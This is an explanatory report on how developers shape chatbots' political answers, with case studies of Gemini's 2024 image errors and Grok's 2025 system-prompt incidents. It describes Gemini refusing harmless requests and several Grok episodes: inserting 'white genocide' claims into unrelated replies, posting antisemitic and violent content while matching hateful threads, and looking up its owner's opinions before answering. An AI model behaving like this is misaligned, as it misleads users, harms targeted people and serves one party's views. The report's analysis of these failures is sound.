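# Political tuning of chatbots: safety problem, alignment problem or policy choice?

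## What political tuning is and how a chatbot's answers are set

A chatbot is a program that answers written requests in ordinary language. Its answers come from a large language model, a system that has learned from an enormous amount of text to predict which words come next. People often ask chatbots political questions, and the companies that build the models can change the answers. Political tuning is any change a developer makes that shifts how a model treats political or identity-related subjects, whether or not the developer intended it. The term also covers changes to image generators, where the issue is usually whom the model depicts when a user asks for a senator or a soldier.

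Public attention to political tuning dates mostly from 2024, when Google's Gemini generated images of racially diverse Nazis and Founding Fathers, and from 2025, when Elon Musk's company xAI had to explain a series of extreme political replies from its chatbot Grok. In the United States, complaints now come from both parties. Conservatives complain that mainstream chatbots lean left, and liberals that technology companies are courting the Trump administration, according to *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?*, for which researchers at Brookings, a Washington think tank, gave seven chatbots political quizzes. Much of the dispute is about who did what to which part of the system.

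### One question on its way to an answer

When someone asks a chatbot "Is rent control a good idea?", decisions the developer made a year ago affect the reply, and decisions it made that morning may too.

The earliest decisions concern initial training, in which the model learns from text the developer has collected, much of it from the web. For rent control, that might include economics papers, tenants' forums, newspaper editorials and landlords' newsletters. The developer chooses which sites to copy and which filters to run, and the people who wrote the text have almost no say. Changing any of this requires training again, which for a large model takes months and a great deal of money. *From Bias to Positionality* (Murray-Rust, Giaccardi and colleagues, 2026) points out that companies seldom report on models at this stage, although researchers can question a half-finished model directly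 if the developer releases one. In one example from the paper, the makers of C4, a widely used collection of web text, tried to filter out harmful material and in doing so removed text in African-American English and text about LGBTQ people. This filtering counts as political tuning, though probably nobody involved would have called it that.

After initial training, a model can continue a text but is poor at answering questions. Post-training, all the training that follows, gives it its manner, values and limits. Typically the developer shows the model sample answers, then has paid raters (or another model) choose the better of two replies, and adjusts the model towards the kind of reply that wins. If raters prefer a cautious survey of both sides on rent control to a crisp summary of economists' objections, the model will learn to give the survey. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude,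 also rewards it for answers that fit written character traits. One trait listed in *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) is to answer so that no reader could identify the model as conservative or liberal. Developers can redo this work in weeks, sometimes less. Fine-tuning, further training of a finished model on a small, chosen set of examples, is quicker, and outsiders can do it where the developer offers the service or lets people download the model. The public usually sees a statement of the intended behaviour but hardly ever sees the raters' choices.

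Whether the initial training text or post-training affects a model's politics more is disputed. *It's the humans, not the data* (2026) compared seven models before and after post-training and found that bias on geopolitical questions came from post-training, contrary to the usual assumption that it comes from the initial text. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) found that models whose initial text contained favourable accounts of AI still behaved better than others after all of them had gone through identical post-training. That experiment tested AI systems' conduct, not their politics, so the findings do not strictly conflict. Together they suggest that a developer cannot rely on post-training to erase the effects of the initial text, or on well-chosen text to guarantee a neutral model.

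Once the model is in service, the developer can change its answers most easily through the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the developer writes and the model reads before every conversation. It can be one line or many pages of plain English, and an instruction such as "give both sides on contested policies" can affect the rent-control answer as soon as somebody saves it. One person with the right access can make such a change. In February 2025 an xAI employee changed Grok's system prompt "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation", according to a co-founder's post reported by Fortune (2025), and xAI reversed the change after users noticed it.

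A business that builds its own product on the model adds further instructions. Anthropic lets such customers configure Claude to reflect their own values, so a tenants' union and a landlords' association could use the same model to give opposite advice. Instructions from different sources will sometimes conflict, so developers need an order of precedence. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the public rulebook for the models behind ChatGPT, puts a few fixed rules first, followed by the company's own system messages, business customers' instructions, users' requests, and finally defaults that context alone can override. OpenAI acknowledges that the person asking about rent control may not know that the layers above their request exist. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), objectivity is a default that users and business customers can override only with an explicit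 instruction. In the same document, the company promises never to use system messages to intentionally compromise objectivity in its own products, but this promise does not bind its business customers.

Most companies keep their system prompts private and instruct the model to conceal them, Murray-Rust and colleagues note. Publishing the prompts helps, but the published text can be incomplete. Anthropic posts current and past prompts for Claude's consumer apps, and the programmer Simon Willison (2026) noticed in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics* that a long section on lyrics had appeared within days of news that music publishers were suing the company. Claude's output also included rules for ending a conversation that were not in the published text, and attributed them to extra blocks of instructions for particular features. That output is weak evidence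 of where the rules came from, but the published text clearly lacks them. xAI's published prompts had a worse gap. The company blamed Grok's antisemitic posts of July 2025 on a prompt containing a line that, according to Willison in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, had never appeared in the prompts it published.

Developers can also use prompt rewriting, which automatically changes a user's request before it reaches the model that answers it. Image generators often do this to turn a few words into a detailed description. A text chatbot could similarly add "cover the arguments for and against" to the question about rent control. The developer can change the rewriting rule about as quickly as a system prompt, and the user still sees only what they typed.

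Many chatbots also search the web before they reply, so whoever decides which sources the search favours influences the answer. In the Brookings test, Truth Search, the chatbot of Donald Trump's social network Truth Social, cited only a handful of outlets, all of them conservative. It still scored on the liberal side of both quizzes, so controlling the sources was not enough to control the answers. A search can also introduce a slant that nobody planned. When users asked Grok 4 what it thought, it looked up what Musk or xAI had said. In a statement that Willison quoted, xAI treated this as a fault to correct. Readers can check the sources that such an answer cites, but they can't check the rule used to select them.

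Finally, a filter may check the reply before the user sees it and block it or replace it with a refusal. Developers can adjust a filter in hours and rarely publish its rules. From outside, a refusal looks the same whichever layer produced it. For example, Gemini declined every question in the Brookings quizzes, saying that an AI has no political beliefs, and nobody outside Google can tell from those replies whether training, a system prompt or a filter was responsible.

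### Wanted, done, disclosed

Public argument about slanted chatbots often mixes up what the developer wanted, whether the model did it, and whether anyone told the users. A chatbot's answer is evidence only of what the model did. Murray-Rust and colleagues make a related distinction between intended and enacted behaviour, and separate both from the outlook of the people who built the model, which can influence the model without anyone deciding that it should.

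OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not always behave as it intends. Its staff usually write the Model Spec to describe behaviour up to three months ahead of the current models. They concede that training can teach a model something the document rules out, or teach it the right replies for reasons that fail in new situations. OpenAI argues that a public target helps people tell "whether a behavior is a bug or a feature". That seems right. It also implies, though OpenAI does not say so, that a developer with no published aims can later call any embarrassing answer a bug.

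A control failure is a result the developer did not intend, produced by a change the developer made. The C4 filter is a clear case. Anyone who uses the term, however, assumes that a company has a single intention. Neowin reported that in May 2025 xAI blamed an unauthorised edit to Grok's system prompt for the chatbot's replies on a political topic. The edit had apparently produced replies that the person who made it wanted and the company said it did not want, and nobody had told the users about it.

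### Aligned with whom, and safe from what

People who call a slanted chatbot "misaligned" may mean either of two things. One is that it lacks intent alignment, which means trying to do what its developer or user wants, whether or not what they want is good. In *Clarifying “AI Alignment”*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano (2018) called an AI aligned with its operator, H, if it "is trying to do what H wants it to do". He deliberately left out the problem of working out which thing is right. An assistant who buys you apples in the mistaken belief that you like them is still aligned with you, because the definition requires trying, not success. Christiano admitted that it is unclear what "trying" means for a machine.

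The other idea is that the model should act on good values, or at least on values that people of differing outlooks could accept. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, the philosopher Iason Gabriel (2020) divided the problem into the technical question of how to get values into a machine reliably and the normative question of which values to put there. Because people's intentions can be misinformed or malicious, a model that follows them perfectly may still act badly. Gabriel argues that the task is to find fair principles that people can endorse despite their moral disagreements, which doesn't require developers to find the one true morality first.

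A hypothetical case shows how much the two ideas can differ. The owner of a chatbot company dislikes rent control and has the engineers train the model to argue against it in the tone of a neutral summary. A tenant asks whether rent control is a good idea and gets three paragraphs on shrinking housing supply, with half a sentence on the people who keep their homes. The model is intent-aligned with the developer because it did what the developer wanted. It is misaligned by Gabriel's standard, since tenants would probably not agree to a rule that lets the owner present an opinion as a neutral summary. It is also not intent-aligned with the tenant, who wanted an overview, so a description of a model as intent-aligned needs to specify whose intent it follows.

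The same answer could have come about differently. Suppose the company wanted balance, but its raters happened to prefer confident replies that sounded like an economics lecture. The slant would then be a control failure. Whether it would also be a failure of intent alignment is less obvious, because a model that tries to be balanced but has a faulty picture of balance is like the assistant with the apples. Judged by values, little has changed, and the answer misleads the tenant just as much.

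A defender of the answer could reasonably reply that many economists oppose rent control and that a good summary should reflect this. As Murray-Rust and colleagues note, claims of bias are always relative to some unstated standard, so a critic who compares the answer with expert opinion will judge it differently from one who wants equal space for each side.

The meaning of "safety" varies just as much. In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) define the field broadly, as research aimed at preventing or reducing harms from AI systems, including bias, misinformation and distortions of the democratic process. They argue for this definition over a common narrower one that covers only catastrophes, chiefly from future systems. The rent-control chatbot is a safety problem in the broad sense if it does real harm by misleading people, and in the narrow sense only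 if the tuning leads to a catastrophe. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) defines safety by intention rather than scale, as the avoidance of unintended harmful outcomes. Under that definition, the accidental slant is a safety matter and the deliberate one is not, even though the tenant reads the same answer in both cases.

Even the wide definition does not cover every complaint. Harding and Kirk-Giannini grant that questions of power and legitimacy do not fit naturally into the language of harm reduction. One obvious objection of this kind to the owner's chatbot is that nobody gave the owner the right to influence so many people's opinions at once.

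Three claims about political tuning recur in the debate, and more than one could be true of the same case. The first is that it is a policy choice, like a newspaper's choice of editorial line. The second is that it reveals a control failure, because developers who adjust how a model handles politics keep getting results they did not intend. The third is that it is dangerous in itself, even when the model does exactly what its developer wanted.

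## Rewriting image requests for diversity: Gemini and its predecessors

A user who asks an image generator for "a CEO" has not specified the person's gender or skin colour. The model fills these gaps with whatever was common in its training pictures, which in the early generators usually meant a white man. Developers tried to correct this by rewriting users' prompts. In February 2024, Google's attempt failed so publicly that the company stopped its generator from producing any pictures of people.

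*Stable Bias* (Luccioni, Akiki and colleagues, 2023) tested three image generators, including OpenAI's DALL-E 2 from 2022, by asking for a "photo portrait" of people in about 150 occupations. Because the researchers did not want to assign a race to invented faces, they also generated portraits from prompts that varied the gender and ethnicity, and had software sort these into 12 groups by visual similarity. They then checked which group each occupation picture most resembled. For "CEO" and "director", over 97% of DALL-E 2's pictures fell into a single group, which consisted mostly of portraits from prompts that said "White", "Caucasian" or "man", or left the gender or ethnicity out. The original problem is usually summarized as 97% of DALL-E 2's CEOs being white men, but the study measured resemblance and did not count white men. The skew was still far larger than in real life, since women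 held 29.1% of CEO jobs and 39.6% of director jobs in the US statistics the researchers used. Across all occupations, 74% of DALL-E 2's pictures fell into that group, against 47% for Stable Diffusion 1.4, a rival with openly available code. The group associated with Black women got 0.1%.

Some of this bias came from the web pictures the models learned from. Some came from a filter that, like the C4 text filter, had an unintended effect. OpenAI had removed sexually explicit pictures from the training data, and because women appeared in those pictures disproportionately often, removing them made the model's bias worse.

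In July 2022, OpenAI announced in *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2* that, to reduce bias, it now applied a technique "at the system level" whenever a prompt described a person without giving race or gender, as "firefighter" does. In its internal test, users were 12 times more likely to say that the pictures included people of diverse backgrounds after the change. OpenAI did not explain how the technique worked, and users suspected that it added words to their prompts. In NBC News' *No quick fix*, Max Woolf, a data scientist at BuzzFeed, described the rumoured method as inserting "male" or "female", or "Black", "Asian" or "Caucasian", at random. Woolf had also noticed that the updated generator followed his prompts less accurately. OpenAI's spokesperson neither confirmed nor denied the rumour, and spoke in general terms about tackling bias at all levels of the system.

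It is hard to say how well the remedy worked. *Easily Accessible Text-to-Image Generation Amplifies Demographic Stereotypes at Large Scale* (2022) found that DALL-E now gave a range of skin tones for occupations, although prompts mentioning Africa still produced scenes of poverty. But DALL-E 2 was the least diverse of the three systems that Luccioni and colleagues tested. They released their 97% figure in March 2023, eight months after the remedy, so people who cite it as the state of things before OpenAI acted have the order of events wrong. The remedy may not have been active in their tests, however. In the later, published version of the paper, they explain that they could reach DALL-E 2 only through OpenAI's programming interface (API), and could not tell whether OpenAI was editing their prompts or even whether they were using the same model from one day to the next.

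### From the request to the picture

OpenAI was much more open about its next generator, which it built into ChatGPT. The *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023), the safety document for that release, describes what happened to a request at each stage.

ChatGPT could refuse an image request, and classifiers and lists of banned terms screened it. If the request got through, GPT-4, the language model behind ChatGPT, rewrote it and passed the new text to the image model, DALL-E 3. Most of the rewriting added visual detail, because DALL-E 3 drew better pictures from long descriptions. Some of it enforced company policy. GPT-4 removed the names of public figures, so a request for LeBron James as a jockey became one for "a professional basketball player as a jockey". If the user had not said what the people looked like, GPT-4 could add a race and a gender. Another classifier checked the finished picture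 and could block it.

The system prompt contained the instructions for rewriting. OpenAI had tuned them after an early trial in which the people in users' pictures were mostly white, young and female, a different skew from DALL-E 2's. It also tried having a separate model rewrite requests a second time. On OpenAI's own test of the behaviour it wanted, this raised the score from 64.0 to 75.3 with GPT-4, and to 77.1 with a smaller model fine-tuned for the task. OpenAI warned that these scores are meaningful only relative to each other. It launched without the second rewrite, citing delay and complexity.

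OpenAI wrote that it had "consciously chosen" to show more diverse groups when the user did not specify their make-up. It also acknowledged that rewriting could change the meaning of a request, and that early versions added people to scenes that had none. In one of its examples, rewriting added "a middle-aged Filipino man with tan skin and curly dark hair" and a young white woman with freckles to a picture of tiny potato kings in a palace of golden potatoes. OpenAI published this four months before the Gemini incident.

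The requests for potato kings and the Founding Fathers go wrong in the same way. A rewriting rule has to separate requests that leave race and gender open, such as "a firefighter", from requests that do not. "The Founding Fathers" doesn't mention race either, but it refers to historical people whose race is known. If the instruction is to diversify any group whose race the user has not stated, a language model that can correctly name the signers of the Declaration of Independence may still add a racial descriptor.

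Even an unreliable rule of this kind would constantly produce errors that users see, because generators often return several pictures at once. Suppose a user asks for a historical scene and gets four images, each with an even chance of receiving a descriptor that contradicts the history. The chance that all four are correct is (1/2)⁴, or 1 in 16, so about 94% of such requests return at least one wrong picture. That error rate is invented for illustration, and nobody outside Google knows the real one. But if the rule misfired on only one image in ten, 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34% of requests, would still include an error. With millions of users, some of whom are looking for errors, even a rare error will appear on social media within days.

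Wan, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation*, measured how requests for diversity affect the accuracy of historical images. They compiled 756 cases of groups in real historical events, with the race or gender of the participants taken from Wikipedia, and asked DALL-E 3 and Stable Diffusion 2 to show the participants' faces. Then they repeated the requests with a phrase such as "from diverse racial groups" added. On average, the added phrases lowered factual accuracy by about 11%. On one measure, how often a picture was right about which of seven racial groups were present and which were absent, DALL-E 3 scored 64.9% without an added phrase and between 56% and 57% with one.

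The generators were therefore getting much of history wrong before anyone asked them for diversity. Wan and colleagues also found a fairly simple fix. When a language model first looked up who had taken part in the event and added the facts to the prompt, DALL-E 3's score rose to between 68% and 70%, above its original level, even with the diversity phrase still in place. That makes it difficult to argue that diversity and historical accuracy are simply incompatible. The rewriting step needs more information about the request. The researchers wanted to test Gemini too, but Google had already turned the feature off.

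### Gemini in February 2024

Google added image generation to its Gemini chatbot at the start of February 2024, using the Imagen 2 model. Within about three weeks, users on X were posting its mistakes. Gemini produced images of racially diverse Nazis, and when asked for German soldiers of the 1930s, it could return a set with no white men. It also seemed to refuse requests for pictures of white men, as the newsletter Stratechery pointed out. The New York Post put the story on its cover and House Republicans reposted it with the caption "Joe Biden's America", according to *Google hits pause on Gemini’s people pictures*, published the same week in the technology newsletter Platformer. Google paused Gemini's image generation of people on 22 February.

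The next day, Prabhakar Raghavan (2024), a senior vice president at Google, gave two causes for the problems in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of people, and this tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range", which explains the soldiers. The model had also become far more cautious over time than Google intended, and it was treating harmless prompts as sensitive and refusing them.

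Raghavan doesn't mention rewriting in his post, and his word "tuned" could refer to training, a system prompt or a rewriting rule. Outsiders said that Gemini rewrote users' requests, and they had good grounds. OpenAI had documented the same method and the same kind of error, and Platformer's writer had watched ChatGPT add race and gender to his own requests. Platformer also advertised a podcast interview with Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, as covering why Gemini rewrites prompts to show more diversity. The wording is Platformer's, but it would be an odd way to promote the interview if Hassabis had denied the rewriting. Rewriting is the most likely cause of the wrong pictures. It explains the refusals less well, although Platformer blamed it for those too. Adding "diverse" to a request for a white man would produce the wrong picture, but Gemini often produced no picture at all.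 A language model or filter that had become too sensitive to mentions of race fits that better, and is also what Raghavan described.

In March 2024 Axios reported that Imagine, Meta's image generator in Instagram and Facebook messages, was making the same kind of historical errors as Google's Gemini. Meta has published much less than Google about the problem. Any correction for bias in Imagine's underlying model, Emu, seems to have been patchy at best. *Evaluating and comparing gender bias across four text-to-image models* (2025) found that Emu was more balanced overall than two versions of Stable Diffusion, yet 98% of the CEOs it generated were men. The same company's images could thus have too much diversity in eighteenth-century scenes and too little among CEOs.

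### What Google meant to do

Many conservatives took the pictures as proof that Google wanted to remove white people from history. Some of what they pointed to is real. Google's AI principles committed the company to avoiding unfair bias. During the row, Jack Krawczyk, who led the Gemini product, wrote on X that Google designed its image generation to reflect its global user base, took representation seriously and would continue to do so for open-ended requests. Critics also circulated older posts by Google staff about racism and white privilege. Nobody at Google claimed that the wide range of people in the pictures was an accident. The company's communications team called it "generally a good thing", while conceding that Gemini was "missing the mark".

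Google denied wanting the results that caused the outrage. Raghavan wrote that the company did not want Gemini to refuse pictures of any particular group or to produce inaccurate historical ones, and that someone who asks for "a white veterinarian with a dog" should get exactly that. Sergey Brin, Google's co-founder, told developers in March 2024 that the company had got image generation wrong, mostly because it had not tested thoroughly. He added that Google had not fully understood why Gemini's text answers leaned left in many cases, and that it had not intended this. Platformer, an independent newsletter, interpreted the failure to depict white people as "a bug rather than a policy choice". Dave Willner, who had run trust and safety at OpenAI, told the newsletter that the problem was solvable but would take a lot of work. Guessing from his experience of the same job, he said the people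 doing it at Google had probably lacked the resources to do it properly in the time they had.

An embarrassed company's denial is weak evidence on its own. The pictures are stronger evidence that the errors were unintended. Someone who wanted to flatter minorities would hardly put them in Nazi uniform, but a crude rule that adds descriptors to any group of people would. A political motive also can't explain the Filipino man among OpenAI's potatoes. Meta's errors suggest a weakness in the method rather than a peculiarity of Google's staff. The three companies plausibly shared a political culture as well as a method, which may explain why they all wanted to correct the same skew, but it doesn't mean they wanted the historical errors.

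The critics have a stronger case about testing. "Founding Fathers" and "German soldiers" are ordinary requests, and a tester who typed either one a few times would probably have seen the problem. Raghavan's post lists traps the team had tried to avoid, such as violent or sexual pictures and depictions of real people. Companies test for the failures they worry about, and Google's team evidently worried about pictures with too few minorities in them. It does not seem to have worried enough about the opposite error. The team's political outlook may well have contributed to that, even if nobody intended it.

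So Google intended the variety in pictures of footballers and dog walkers, a policy choice that people can reasonably support or oppose. The non-white German soldiers and the refusals were control failures. Google carelessly released the feature without enough testing, but it did not want these results. Brin's remark about text is a separate matter, because a lean in written answers can come from training without any rewriting of requests. The arguments over alignment later in this report cover whether the pictures also count as specification gaming, in which a system satisfies the letter of a badly written goal. The incident has remained relevant in politics, and a 2025 US executive order cites pictures like these.

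### The same requests in 2025 and 2026

Google began to restore pictures of people in August 2024, first for paying subscribers. OpenAI meanwhile replaced DALL-E 3 with a generator built into its GPT-4o model, and tested it specifically for the Gemini error. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) describes prompts, such as "the founding fathers", for which a correct picture has no demographic variety. DALL-E 3's pictures matched expectations 92% of the time and GPT-4o's 97%. If those rates apply to each picture independently, a user who asks for four would get at least one wrong picture about 28% of the time with DALL-E 3 and 11% with GPT-4o. OpenAI did not publish the number of prompts, so the difference between the two scores may be less reliable than it looks. OpenAI also holds that a user who explicitly asks for a Founding Father of another race should get one, an exception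 that Google's critics rarely discussed.

OpenAI was also changing its method. The GPT-4o addendum proposes to improve variety by adding more diverse examples to post-training. A model trained this way could learn from context when variety makes sense, whereas a rewriting rule has to specify when. The disadvantage is that outsiders can't read a preference learned in training as they can a rewritten prompt that the company shows them.

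The older problem has persisted much more than the historical one. In *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, Balestrio (2026) asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 for "a person", "a human being", "an individual" and "someone", giving each model each prompt 400 times. Face-analysis software then estimated the race and gender of the people in the 3,200 images.

| Generator | Tester and requests | Men | White |
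|---|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 3 | OpenAI: single people, such as "a doctor" | 86% | 90% |
| GPT-4o | OpenAI: the same | 79% | 67% |
| GPT Image 1.5 | Balestrio: "a person" and similar | 71% | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | Balestrio: the same | 6% | 96% |

The software classified none of Google's 1,600 pictures as showing a Black person. Two years earlier, the company had apologised for the opposite problem. Google's model produced women almost every time, while OpenAI's produced men for 99% of the requests for "a human being" and women for 73% of those for "someone". No sensible policy would call for that pattern, which looks like an accident of which words appeared near which pictures in training.

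The table's top and bottom halves are not directly comparable, because the requests and the classifiers differ. Balestrio also used the companies' APIs, so if the Gemini or ChatGPT app rewrites requests before they reach the model, his test would not have detected this. His results describe the models and may not describe what most users see.

Rewriting is now common, mainly because it makes pictures follow detailed requests more closely, but it can make the demographic skew worse. *Aligned but Stereotypical?* (Park, An and colleagues, 2025) compared eight recent downloadable image generators. The four that used a language model to interpret the request showed a stronger skew than the other four. The researchers traced part of this to built-in system prompts that tell the language model to enrich what the user wrote. When they removed these instructions, gendered words became much rarer in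 the text the language model produced from a neutral request. In 64% of cases, the demographic details in that text matched those in the final picture. A request for "a female civil engineer" often produced a picture of a white woman with blonde hair.

They propose a more careful version of what OpenAI and Google had attempted. For each request, the language model works out which stereotypes are likely, then writes new instructions that vary only what the user left open, so "a male art teacher" stays male. This reduced the skew in both generators for which the paper reports detailed scores, with almost no loss of accuracy in following requests, and added between 5% and 23% to the computing time. But the test prompts were all about occupations. A system that treats race as open whenever the user hasn't specified it could still depict the Founding Fathers inaccurately, and would need something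 like Wan and colleagues' fact-finding step to avoid this.

Google's image models seem to have stopped refusing to show white people, though the evidence is indirect. *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias* (2026) requested pictures of people of 14 named ethnicities and nationalities, White among them, from 27 generators, including Google's Nano Banana 2 and Nano Banana Pro. Its reported totals include the full quota of 1,120 pictures from every system. The quota would be hard to reach if Google's models still refused those requests, unless the researchers retried failed requests without mentioning it.

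The public has less evidence about the newest image generators than it had about those available in 2025. OpenAI released ChatGPT Images 2.0 in April 2026 and Images 2.5 in September. Images 2.0 can search the web before it generates a picture, which should help with historical accuracy. Neither OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) for Images 2.0 nor OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026) reports a test of demographic variety or historical accuracy. Both focus on whether the filters block forbidden pictures, and neither gives the rate at which harmless requests are wrongly refused, which OpenAI had published for GPT-4o. To find out how often Images 2.5 depicts the Founding Fathers inaccurately, outsiders have to request pictures of them repeatedly and count the errors.

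## Editing the system prompt: Grok

Editing the system prompt is the fastest way for a developer to change a text chatbot's politics, since the edit affects every user as soon as it goes live. When Grok's answers moved to the right in July 2025, Lucas Hansen of CivAI, a nonprofit that explains what AI can do, pointed to such an edit, according to *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025).

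That speed leaves little time for testing. In a July 2025 statement, which the Dutch-language page *Groks instructies* quotes at length, xAI said it tests a new model first on its own, then connected to Grok's account on X, with the account's system prompt and a range of user types. xAI says it tests other changes too, but gives much less detail about those tests. A quick check can easily miss a problem, which is why users so often find problems before the company does. To take an invented example, if a new sentence ruins one reply in a thousand, someone who tries 200 questions has an 82% chance (0.999²⁰⁰) of seeing nothing wrong, while a bot that writes a million replies a day will publish about a thousand bad ones.

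People can talk to Grok privately in an app or publicly on X, where its account, @grok, replies to posts that tag it. xAI now publishes prompts for both on GitHub, a code-sharing site. The public account caused most of the trouble in 2025, and users could save its replies before anyone deleted them.

### February and May 2025: edits that xAI disowned

xAI released Grok 3 in February 2025, and Musk promoted it as "maximally truth-seeking". Within days it told users that Musk and Donald Trump deserved the death penalty, and xAI patched that. Users then found a new line in the system prompt, which xAI left open for them to see: "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". Grok had been leaving such sources out of its answers. As Nolan (2025), in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*, reported, co-founder Igor Babuschkin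 blamed an employee who had come from OpenAI and had not "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet". He added that Musk was not involved, and that the quick reversal proved the value of open prompts.

The incident was brief, but xAI did not say when the line was added, and nobody outside the company has confirmed who wrote it or why. It is also unclear whether removing the line restored Grok's earlier behaviour. When Fortune tried users' questions in February, Grok said Musk "amplifies disinformation". By April it no longer named Musk and Trump as major sources of disinformation, although xAI said the prompt had not changed, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025). The Decoder suspected fine-tuning or an adjustment to Grok's output. Asked to be more open about such controls, Babuschkin replied "Good point". Different wording or chance could also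 explain the change, since a chatbot may answer the same question differently on different days.

On 14 May, Grok's public account began adding remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa to its replies to unrelated questions. The phrase refers to a far-right conspiracy theory about the killing of white farmers. One user had asked about a picture of a dog, and another had asked for a baseball player's statistics. The account posted an apology for going off topic, then went off topic again.

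xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" of the public account's prompt at about 3:15 that morning, Pacific time. The change, it said, "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic" and broke company policy. xAI had restored the old prompt by 16 May, so the episode lasted two days at most. The company disclosed neither the wording of the instruction nor the name of the person who added it.

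The only available wording of the instruction comes from Grok, which told users it had been instructed to "accept the narrative of 'white genocide' in South Africa as real" and to reflect this even in answers to unrelated questions. Such an instruction would explain why Grok raised the subject in unrelated conversations. But *xAI blames unnamed unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations* rightly warns that Grok's account is unreliable. A language model that has just written something strange can also invent a plausible reason for it.

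Suspicion fell on Musk, who was born in South Africa and had often promoted the theory. The day before the change, he had shared a video of roadside crosses that supposedly marked murdered white farmers. When users asked Grok about the video, it replied that the crosses commemorated farmers of every race. Gizmodo's *Elon Musk’s xAI Says ‘Unauthorized Modification’ Made Grok Spout White Genocide Conspiracy* guessed that Musk was responsible, but conceded that it had no proof and that employees might have acted on their own to please him, which would also fit the timing.

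On 15 May, Grok also cast doubt on the figure of six million Jews killed in the Holocaust, which it attributed to "mainstream" sources. The Decoder suggested that an instruction to distrust mainstream accounts of South Africa had also affected Grok's answers about the Holocaust. But Grok's ordinary instructions may be enough to explain its response. The prompts xAI published that week described Grok as "extremely skeptical", according to TechYes' *xAI posts Grok’s behind-the-scenes prompts*, and a general instruction to be sceptical makes no exception for well-established facts. By 21 May, Grok was relying on mainstream academic sources for both subjects.

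### July 2025: the edit xAI wanted and the one it didn't

Musk openly supported the next change. In June, after a user complained that Grok had described right-wing violence in America as deadlier than left-wing violence, Musk accused the chatbot of "parroting legacy media" and promised a fix. On 4 July he announced that xAI had "improved @Grok significantly", PolitiFact reported. That weekend, xAI added an instruction to "assume subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased" and another that encouraged "politically incorrect" claims if Grok could substantiate them. Both appeared in the published prompt, and xAI did not call either unauthorised.

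Grok's answers soon changed. When a user asked whether electing more Democrats would be bad, Grok answered that it would be "detrimental", citing the conservative Heritage Foundation, and praised the "needed reforms" of Project 2025, a conservative plan for government. The same user then asked about electing more Republicans, and Grok replied that this wasn't inherently bad. In *No Grok No*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out that Grok seemed to have relied on whichever source its search found. The slant could therefore have come from the search, with or without the new instructions. The two explanations are compatible, because a model told to treat the media as biased may give more weight to a think tank.

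xAI removed the line about political incorrectness from the public account's prompt on the evening of 8 July, according to TechYes. By then Grok had been praising Hitler.

xAI's account of that episode starts at about 11 p.m. on 7 July, Pacific time, with an update to an "upstream code path". This is software that prepares the text a model will read before the model reads it. The update added a block of old instructions that xAI no longer meant to use. Over the next 16 hours, Grok's public account posted antisemitic replies, called itself "MechaHitler" and wrote violent fantasies about a named user. xAI switched the account's replies off at 3:13 p.m. on 8 July.

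To find the cause, xAI ran ablations, experiments in which engineers remove parts of a system and see what changes. It blamed three instructions. One described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". The other two, which had no political content, were to match the tone and context of the post it was answering and to "reply to the post just like a human, keep it engaging". xAI said that these lines led Grok to put an engaging reply ahead of its values and to reinforce whatever views users had already expressed in the thread, including hate speech. Musk had written on 9 July that Grok was "too compliant to user prompts", as quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025).

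If several people in a thread have made antisemitic jokes, a chatbot that follows an instruction to match their tone will reply with another. In a gardening thread, the same instruction would produce a friendly remark about tomatoes. A reviewer looking for political slant would probably overlook "keep it engaging", and a tester would have to try unpleasant threads to see the problem.

Outsiders had reasons to doubt that a prompt could cause all this. Before xAI published its explanation, Simon Willison had guessed that the published lines about the media and political incorrectness were to blame. Mowshowitz thought those lines were far too weak to have this effect and suspected that xAI had also fine-tuned the model. Grok's account had announced on 8 July that xAI would "update the model where training could be improved", which also suggested a fault in training. Three days later, xAI said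 the cause was independent of the underlying model.

xAI's version has one good piece of evidence behind it. Grok's private app, by all the reports Mowshowitz had seen, stayed normal while the public account was praising Hitler. If the two used the same model, a fault in training would probably have affected both. But the programmer Ian Bicking, whose objection Willison passed on, pointed out that editing the prompt doesn't turn other companies' models into Nazis. Even if the added lines set off the behaviour, something about Grok's training left it easy to set off. xAI's statement included no results from the ablations, so nobody outside the company can tell how much each line contributed.

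xAI blamed its own software update for the July incident, which makes it a control failure by the company's own account. Some later coverage, such as eWeek's *Elon Musk’s AI Chatbot Struggles to Provide Neutral Political Answers*, mistakenly says xAI blamed a rogue employee, which was its explanation in February and May. Grok's answers about Democrats a day or two before the July incident were much closer to what Musk had asked for.

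### Grok 4 looks up its owner

xAI released Grok 4 on the night of 9 July, the day after it silenced the public account. Users soon noticed that the new model sometimes checked Musk's opinions before giving its own. Willison (2025), in *Grok*, described how he bought a subscription and saw this on his first attempt. He asked whom Grok supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians, and demanded a one-word answer. The app displays a summary of the model's reasoning, in which Grok noted that Musk's stance "could provide context, given his influence". It searched X for Musk's posts on the subject and answered "Israel".

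Other users saw the same thing with questions about abortion, immigration and the First Amendment. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) reported that a question about the best kind of mango prompted no such search. Grok also did not search for Musk's views every time. In one reported case, it looked for its own past opinions instead and answered "Palestine".

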